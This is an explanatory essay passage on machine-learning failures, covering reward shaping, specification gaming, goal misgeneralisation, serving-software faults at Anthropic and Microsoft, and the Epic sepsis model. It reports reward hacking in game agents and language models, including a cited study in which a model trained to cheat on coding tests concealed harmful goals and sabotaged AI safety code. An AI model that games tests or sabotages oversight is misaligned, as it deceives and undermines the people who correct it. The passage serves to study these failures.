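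With discounting, a single loop no longer pays exactly 0, but the total over a whole ride still does not depend on the route. Write s₀ for the starting state and s_T for the state after T steps. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the start and the end cancel. If the ride goes on indefinitely and the potential stays bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards 0, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That amount is the same for every policy, so adding it cannot change their ranking. A policy that is best with the extra reward is therefore also best without it, and vice versa. For rides that end, the final state's potential must count as 0, or an agent could gain reward by falling over in a state with high potential.

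Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form may make a poor policy the best one, unless the developer knows more about the environment than the theorem assumes. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

The guarantee preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, the best policy stays wrong. It also applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. Some advice is hard to express as a potential, which is one reason developers still add rewards that lack the guarantee.

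DeepMind (2020) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The developers wanted an agent to finish the race as quickly as possible and gave it an additional reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to go round in circles. DeepMind attributes this to the extra reward not being derived from a potential function, as Ng and colleagues did for the bicycle.

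Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, show why developers take the risk of rewarding intermediate steps. They wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another, but the arm never learned the task when it was rewarded only for a finished stack. In one version, they therefore gave rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. While designing these rewards, they found that some agents would not stack the brick, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Other agents flipped the brick over, because the code calculated a reward from the wrong point on it.

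A coding error can also reverse the reward. Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix lists reversing the sign of the fitness function as something a hacker might do to a deployed system. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe reversing the sign by accident during training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The training ran overnight, and by morning the model was producing fluent obscenities. Training had already changed the model's weights, so correcting the code would not have repaired it, and they had to train it again.

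### The program that paused Tetris

The paused game comes from Tom Murphy's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. He wrote it for a humorous conference, but the software it describes works. Murphy wanted a program that could play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without being given their rules.

The program first learns from a short recording of a person playing. The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and a game stores values such as the score, the level and the player's position in fixed places there. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some of these values go up. His program searches the recording for lists of memory locations whose values rise as the person plays. It compares two moments by the first location on a list and uses the next location only if the first is tied, so World 2, level 1 of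 Super Mario Bros. ranks above World 1, level 4. The program uses a weighted collection of these lists as its objective. It also saves the person's button presses in ten-frame chunks, each lasting a sixth of a second. Murphy writes that this "concludes the learning we do from the example input".

The program then plays on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore its exact state. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of future button presses, each between 50 and 800 frames long. It tries each sequence and uses the learned objective to compare the memory before and after. It then returns to the saved state, plays the most promising ten frames, and repeats the process from the new position.

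This worked well on Super Mario Bros. and terribly on Tetris, in which the player has to pack falling pieces into complete lines. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as soon as it could, in positions that Murphy calls worse than random. It never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed Start, which pauses the game, and left it paused. The program could press Start because the recording included the presses needed to get through the menus.

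Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe the event correctly but not its cause. The program worked out its utility function for Tetris from the recording, so nobody designed one. It found the pause by trying out possible futures during a game, after Murphy's learning stage had finished, and not through training. The failure therefore took place in the performance phase, although it is one of the founding examples of a learning-phase failure.

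The learned objective still contributed, because it had a fault that arose during learning and that the search then used during play. In the game Bubble Bobble, the same program got into difficulty, paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that a pause probably counts as modest progress under the learned objective, because some values in memory, such as the position in the background music, keep rising. The lists the program learned from Tetris also seem to include frame counters, which rise steadily whatever the player does. Such values are shortcuts in the same sense as those learned by image classifiers. They always rose while a person was playing properly, so nothing in the recording distinguished them from success.

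That division is slightly too simple, because the program keeps adjusting during the performance phase. As it plays, it gives more weight to button sequences that seem to bring progress and less to others, though its objective stays fixed. In Tetris, the program's poor play was a bigger problem than the pause. Murphy considered banning the Start button and disliked the idea, but without the button the program would have lost the game with no lines completed.

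His paper also records a misdiagnosis. To weight a list, the program adds up the changes in its value from each frame to the next. As with a potential, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. The code mistakenly started one frame too early and treated the value of that nonexistent frame as 0. A list that fell from 0.9 to 0.3 should have scored −0.6 and dropped out of the objective, but the bug gave it 0.3. Murphy noticed the bug while writing the paper, and fixing it brought what he calls "a huge breakthrough in the quality of the output". Until then he had spent much of his time tuning the search, which affects how the program performs, when much of the trouble lay in what it had learned.

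A search can exploit a bad objective even when the program has learned nothing. A comment on *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes a school timetabling program that had to minimise students' walks between two buildings a kilometre apart. Its user had entered the distances between the rooms but left out a cafeteria. The program treated the cafeteria as being at distance 0 from everywhere, so it produced a timetable with no walks by its own measure, in which students passed between the buildings through the cafeteria. Like the bicycle's reward, the score omitted something its designers took for granted, but this program had no learning phase.

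Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline lists a 2016 computer game whose characters "designed unauthorized superweapons". A fault in the running software probably produced these weapons, although they looked like an ingenious way to collect reward. The LessWrong post quotes the community manager of Frontier, the game's developer, who attributed them to a networking issue that let computer-controlled ships combine the properties of different guns. A commenter who looked into the reports found that players had described the weapons as random and fairly rare, which would be unexpected if an agent had learned a winning trick.

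### The right reward and the wrong goal

The bicycle agent learned well from a bad reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that was correct every time the agent received it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates a new layout for each level. The character starts at the left, and in the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

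Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels until they played well, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran, jumped and avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but uses them for a goal that its developers did not intend. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent loses its skills in unfamiliar surroundings.

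The reason is the same as for the network that sorted stars from moons by their position. On the training levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right-hand end reach the same place and collect the same reward. The two policies behave differently when the coin is somewhere else, and Langosco and colleagues found that including even a small share of such levels in training greatly reduced the problem.

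Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a means can turn into a goal. The agent moved through a maze with keys and locked chests, and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, and it kept gathering keys it had no use for. The agent got no reward for the keys themselves, unlike in shaping, where a developer adds such rewards. It acquired the habit because collecting every key in training had always led to more reward.

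The identity for error rates distinguishes the two kinds of failure. If a ride counts as an error when the bicycle does not reach its target, the circling agent has an error rate of 100% on the task it trained on, even as its reward climbs. A developer can discover this by watching one ride. The CoinRun agent has a learned error close to zero. Its errors appear only when someone moves the coin, and the identity counts all of them as shift. Watching it play more training levels would not reveal the problem, and neither would checking the reward, which contained no mistake.

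Both can still reasonably be assigned to the learning phase, since in each case the policy was already unsuitable when training ended. The case is weaker for CoinRun, for a reason Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus would have recognised. In the original game, getting the coin and getting to the end are the same achievement, and a designer might have given either as the purpose. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by moving the coin, and the agent's goal is wrong only because they meant it to get the coin.

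### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system collects reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. In some early cases, unlike in the bicycle case, the system interfered with the scoring itself. The LessWrong post describes one such case in Eurisko, an early-1980s program that Douglas Lenat hoped would discover useful rules. Eurisko gave each rule a number for its worth, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's number kept rising. The rule did no useful work. It found the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat then put part of the program where its own rules could not alter it. Eurisko rewrote its rules as it ran, so it had no separate learning and performance phases.

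The problem now matters for language models that write software. In training, developers give a model a programming task and reward it if its code passes a set of automatic tests. Passing the tests is a proxy objective for solving the task, and a model can sometimes pass them, or make the program that runs them report a pass, without solving the task.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such training can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's real training of its models. As they expected, the model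 learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations where the tests had never rewarded misbehaviour. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and it sometimes reasoned about harmful goals of its own before answering, then concealed them in the answer. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

The result combines two failures that the bicycle and CoinRun examples show separately. The model learned a wrong reward well, because the tests rewarded cheating. Its sabotage, which the tests did not reward, came from how it generalised what it had learned. One of the remedies supports this reading. When MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training instructions to present the cheating as acceptable, the model went on cheating in training, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the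 same and the model learned much the same tricks, but it generalised from them differently.

The study was not designed to measure how often this happens in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of the tricks and picked tasks on which the tricks would work. Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations resembling those used in that training, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked on longer tasks with software tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the fault was gone.

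Cheating, in which a model meets the scoring rule without doing the task, also complicates the measurement of finished models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how the attempts in which the model had cheated were scored.

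The same attempts can give a model different time horizons, depending on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It completes 9 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 6. If evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 45% and its time horizon is below eight hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70%, and if they discard the 5 cheating attempts, it is 60%. Either rate puts the horizon above eight hours.

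Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers the work as requested. Discarding the attempts in which it cheats comes closer to measuring what it can do when it tries the task honestly, but only if the tasks on which it cheats are no harder for it than the rest. A model may well cheat most on tasks where it could not otherwise succeed. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model meets the scoring program's criteria, which is what a faulty training reward would have reinforced.

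An evaluation of this kind does not change a model's weights, and the model receives no reward for a high score. The cheating therefore takes place in the performance phase, like the pause in Tetris. The model most likely learned to cheat from training on rewards that cheating could satisfy, but testing the finished model cannot confirm that. Confirming it would require training a similar model on rewards without the loophole and checking whether it still cheats.

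## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults: a trained model run by defective software

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three faults in the software that ran the models for customers. The training was apparently sound, unlike that of the X-ray classifiers and the CoinRun agent, which had learned the wrong thing. None of the repairs involved retraining, so this is a very clear case of a performance-phase failure.

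### How software can spoil a sound model's words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score z for how well that token would continue the text so far. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)]

V is the size of the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. When T is close to 0, the most probable token gets nearly all the probability, and when T is exactly 0, the software picks that token. At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again.

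Most of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary would be nonsense at any given point. Claude's software therefore uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Suppose a model has to continue "The opposite of hot is" and gives "cold" a probability of 0.95, "not" 0.02, "the" 0.015 and "usually" 0.01. These add up to 0.995, so with a threshold of 0.99 the software draws from these four and discards the rest. If a sorting error removes "cold" from the list, the remaining three probabilities add up to only 0.045. The software would then pick "not" 44% of the time, "the" 33% and "usually" 22%, although the model's weights and scores have not changed. The answer may go badly wrong if the software picks "not", but after "usually" the model can still write "cold" and the reader will notice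 nothing.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. These servers gave worse answers to the short requests, and Anthropic does not explain why.

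At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests over its machines, that sent many more short requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

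About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted messages can affect many users because each user sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, since 1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30. The actual errors were not independent because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one message was likely to get the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a much higher share of their messages misrouted than the average user did.

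Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, with Bedrock due by 18 September. In an early notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That is a fair description of 0.8% but less so of 16%, though Anthropic did acknowledge in the notice that the impact had grown after 29 August.

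### Foreign characters and a missing favourite

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning, one of three kinds of hardware on which Anthropic runs Claude. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it runs before installing new software.

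The remaining fault had the opposite effect and could make the most probable token disappear. It traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Part of the software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them faster. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could therefore give different results. For example, if one step records the highest probability as 0.9512 and another records the same token's probability as 0.95, a search for tokens at least as probable as the maximum finds nothing. Anthropic installed a workaround.

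In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem properly, and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. They installed the new code on 26 August, although another passage of the postmortem gives the 25th. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation is designed to tolerate mistakes about the least probable tokens on its list, but a compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong results.

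This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 had the same problem. Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September and added it the same day to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this fault affected, either. To fix the bug permanently, the engineers switched to an exact top-k operation, which was no longer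 as slow as they had believed, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit numbers.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic checks new software with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group of users first, but none of these steps caught the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as in the sentence about hot and cold, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss the bad token. The company also concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

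Noise in test results can hide a fault that affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a model gets 10% of test questions wrong on good servers and 20% on faulty ones. If 0.8% of the questions go to faulty servers, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. If separate test runs were compared from before and after the fault began, each would need more than a million questions to bring the margin of error down to the size of that rise. At the 16% peak, the error rate would be 11.6%, and each run would need about 2,700 questions. The test must also pass through the same routing as customers' requests, because a test run directly on a good server can't detect a routing error at any sample size. Anthropic now says it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

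The faults were also hard to tell apart. They overlapped in time, affected different models on different hardware and produced different symptoms, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change because the change was routine.

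This account comes from Anthropic, the company whose product failed. It wanted to dispel a suspicion that it had been saving money by lowering quality at busy times, which it flatly denied. The evidence is strongest for the output corruption and for Haiku 3.5, where the engineers identified a specific change and reversed it. For the top-k bug in Sonnet 4, which they could not reproduce, the explanation is a reasonable guess.

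### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, after complaints about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explicitly rules out the software that runs the models as a cause and attributes the problems to three changes in the product built around the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users objected, and it restored the old setting on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept working without a record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this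 on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at run time, limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

In each case the weights did not change but the running system got worse, so the identity for error rates would count the loss under execution. But only the discarded reasoning was caused by a bug. The shorter reasoning was a deliberate choice that worked as designed, though Anthropic later called it the wrong trade-off. The system prompt was a written instruction that the model most likely followed. A serving fault can therefore be anything from a compiler error to an unwise instruction, even when everyone agrees that training played no part.

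### 156 incidents at Microsoft

Postmortems cover the incidents that companies choose to explain in public. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, had access to a fuller record. All three worked at Microsoft, and they examined every high-severity incident between April and June 2025 in a large service that runs AI models for customers, 156 in all. ("Inference" is the engineers' word for running a trained model.) They assigned each incident to one of four root causes:

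| Root cause | Incidents | Share | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates; faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers, the technical details sent along with a request; invalid outputs |
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts; exhausted memory or computing capacity; crashes |
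| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems while installing updates; misconfigured alerts |

Training hardly appears in this scheme. The rulebook lists "invalid weights" under model configuration, but the published breakdown of that category contains only headers and invalid outputs. The remedies were quick, as one would expect in the performance phase. Engineers changed code or settings in 28% of the incidents, and in 48% they only monitored the problem until it went away.

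Two people tested a draft rulebook for labelling the incidents on about a fifth of them and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check the labels, the team drew 31 incidents at random, about six from each engineer's share, and labelled them again independently. The two sets of labels agreed about 90% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89.

Kappa corrects the raw agreement for the matches that would occur by luck. If p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share expected by chance, then

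κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because one category contains 60% of the incidents. Two people who assigned labels at random in the table's proportions would agree on 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.60² + 0.04², or about 43% of incidents. Agreement of exactly 90% would therefore give a kappa of about 0.82. Twenty-nine matches out of 31 would give 0.89, so the true agreement was probably nearer 94%. The margin of error is wide because there are so few incidents, and Ranganathan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

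The engineers had good reasons to agree, since they knew the system and had its logs, performance records and internal postmortems. The postmortems already described the root cause, so much of the engineers' work was sorting known causes into four broad categories. Annotators who have only public reports often disagree. When an incident had several causes, the engineers' rule was to choose the one that came earliest in the incident summary. That makes the labels repeatable, but the order of causes depends partly on who wrote the summary. Anthropic's top-k fault involved a compiler error, a rewrite of the sampling code and the removal of a workaround, and two accurate summaries could list different ones first. Kappa measures whether people apply the rules in the same way, so it could be high even if the summaries were misleading.

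The study also provides little evidence of how often software makes answers worse without causing an error. It lists all 156 incidents under HTTP error codes, which a web service returns when a request fails, and monitoring detected 74% of them before any customer complained. A Claude answer with a Thai word in it would presumably have been marked as a success. Invalid outputs account for only about five of the incidents, but that may reflect what the monitoring could detect more than what went wrong.

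### Whether a serving bug is an AI failure

Anthropic's faults fit easily into the performance phase, but under Yampolskiy's later exclusion of bugs in code, they would not count as AI failures at all. The exclusion would also remove most of the Microsoft incidents. The remaining performance-phase failures would mainly be cases such as distribution shift, in which the learned function also contributes to the failure. The exclusion would therefore remove the cases in which the two phases can be told apart.

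His distinction between failures of a system's intelligence and ordinary software accidents does not settle how to classify these faults. A Thai greeting in an English answer is a failure of intelligence if judged by its symptom, because Claude is meant to choose suitable words, but a software accident if judged by its cause, a bad configuration file. The Mind Matters article also mentions an extreme interpretation in which any program with an "if statement" is a simple AI and all its bugs are AI failures. This would include all the software accidents that his distinction excludes.

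A collection of machine learning failures is more useful if it includes serving bugs and records that ordinary software caused them. A user who gets a broken answer cannot tell whether bad configuration or bad training caused it, and for several weeks Anthropic's own staff could not either. Anyone who excluded software bugs would have to diagnose each incident before deciding whether to include it.

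The compiler error existed before Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August, so it was a dormant fault until that change, made during use, activated it. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a development fault, since programmers introduced it while building the software. But it did not arise in the learning phase, because training did not produce it. The two-phase division covers a model's training and use, and has no obvious place for writing the other software that the model runs on.

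### When serving software produces the training data

In the cases so far, the software failed after training had finished. In reinforcement learning of language models, similar software runs during training, because the model has to write answers before they can be rewarded. Developers usually generate these answers with the same kind of fast inference engine that serves customers, and a separate training program then calculates how to change the weights. Both programs load identical weights, so in theory they should give every token the same probability.

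In practice they don't, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The two programs divide up their calculations differently and sometimes use different precision. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many component networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which components the token goes through, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

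A numerical difference between the training program and the inference engine can bias what a model learns. Suppose the training program gives two words, A and B, a probability of 50% each, and both lead to equally good answers, so training should not change their probabilities. The usual method raises A's score by 0.5 each time A appears in a rewarded answer and lowers it by 0.5 each time B does. These changes average 0 if the words appear equally often. But if the inference engine produces A 60% of the time, the average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the model learns to prefer A even though A is no better. If both words lead to equally bad answers, training instead pushes the model away from A, which widens the gap between the two programs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this effect drift,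 following earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used engine, with everything else the same. With vLLM, the model improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the competition problems.

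In further tests with a smaller model and another training method, VeXact again gave more stable training across three random seeds. With the mismatched engine, updates in the first ten steps of one run moved the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens opposite to the intended direction, while with VeXact this happened to none. All of these experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show how much the mismatch matters for other kinds of training.

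Developers can also adjust the training method to compensate for the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles, using an inference engine that stored the weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory. The model initially got 8.2% of test answers right. After 40 steps, it reached 46.5% with a well-matched engine but only 26.4% with the 8-bit one. When they corrected the training formula by subtracting the average push that causes drift, the model also reached 46.5% with the 8-bit engine. One could therefore attribute the fault either to the engine's imprecise probabilities or to a training method that treated them as exact.

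Researchers also disagree about how much the mismatch depends on training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it changes as training goes on and that smaller weight updates suppress it. Li and colleagues found that the purely numerical part stayed roughly constant, but they measured it over only 40 steps, in runs that had not collapsed, so both findings may be right. If smaller updates do prevent the damage, an engineer could fix the problem without changing the inference engine, which would weaken the case for calling it a serving fault.

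The technical report on the model *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that often collapsed because of a few tokens, or even one, to which the inference engine gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program about 0.01. This resembles the fault that put Thai into Claude's English answers, where the software also gave a high probability to a token that should have been rare. For Anthropic's customers, the damage ended when engineers reversed the change. During training, however, the model learns from the stray token, so the damage can pass into the weights. Repairing the inference engine would not then undo it, just as correcting the reversed reward did not repair the model that Ziegler and colleagues had already trained.

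## The Epic sepsis model: flawed training and a changed hospital

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic sepsis model to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. At the University of Michigan, the model had two separate problems. Before the pandemic, it was already poor at telling which patients would develop sepsis, and researchers traced much of this problem to its training. In April 2020, the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model raised so many false alarms that the hospital switched it off.

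In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. But no single test confirms sepsis, and its early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes.

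Epic Systems released the sepsis model in 2018 as part of its electronic records system, which more than half of American hospitals use. The model reads a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and gives a score from 0 to 100. It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic chose the weights using 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems other than Michigan. According to Healthcare Innovation, the encounters date from 2013 to 2015. To label which of these patients had sepsis, Epic used billing codes, which hospitals attach to a stay when they ask for payment.

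### The 2021 validation

External validation tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis mainly from clinical signs, such as failing organs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They counted only the model's scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis.

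The model had an AUC of 0.63, so it ranked 63 in 100 pairs of patients correctly. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's documents and earlier reports gave 0.76 to 0.83. Some journalists misread the AUC as a success rate. For example, Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was correct only 63% of the time.

How often the alerts were right depends on the score at which the hospital raises them. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At that threshold the results were:

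| Measure | Result | Out of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% | Of 100 with sepsis, the model flagged 33 and missed 67 |
| Specificity | 83% | Of 100 without sepsis, it flagged 17 and left 83 alone |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | Of 100 it flagged, 12 had sepsis |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | Of 100 it did not flag, 95 had no sepsis |

In an average group of 100 stays, the model therefore flagged 18 patients, of whom only about 2 had sepsis, and missed 4 others who did. The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks, because sepsis was so uncommon that a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

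The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Wong and colleagues presented this as a poor result because it was only 7% of all the sepsis cases. Epic, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, used the same number to defend the model, as patients whom it would probably have caught and the staff might have missed. Both are fair uses of the figure, but the staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to find those 183 patients, or about 38 alerts for each one.

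Going by the AUCs, the model got 37% of pairs wrong in Michigan, compared with 17% to 24% in Epic's analysis. The gap looks like the shift term in the identity for error rates, but the two analyses also defined sepsis differently, so some of the gap may come from the definition rather than the change of hospital. Karandeep Singh, the senior author of the 2021 study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic was not wrong in its analysis, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients.

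### Predictions that followed the doctors

A prediction that comes before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis may still be too late to help. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rises at 2:15. The patient meets the criteria at 3:00. The model would be credited with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and had ordered treatment.

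This is an example of leakage, in which the inputs contain information that reveals the answer but would be unavailable or useless when somebody needs the prediction. The antibiotic order is also a shortcut, like the hospital cues in the chest X-rays, because it predicts sepsis well in old records without measuring anything about the patient's body. Training encourages a model to use such an order if the training records continue past the start of treatment.

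Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered at Michigan. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. As signs that a clinician suspected sepsis, they took orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a measurement of lactate, a substance that builds up when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. They then scored the same model on the same patients with three different cut-off times:

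| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance. Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the values in the top two rows, so moving the cut-off alone could produce a figure like Epic's or one like Michigan's from the same patients.

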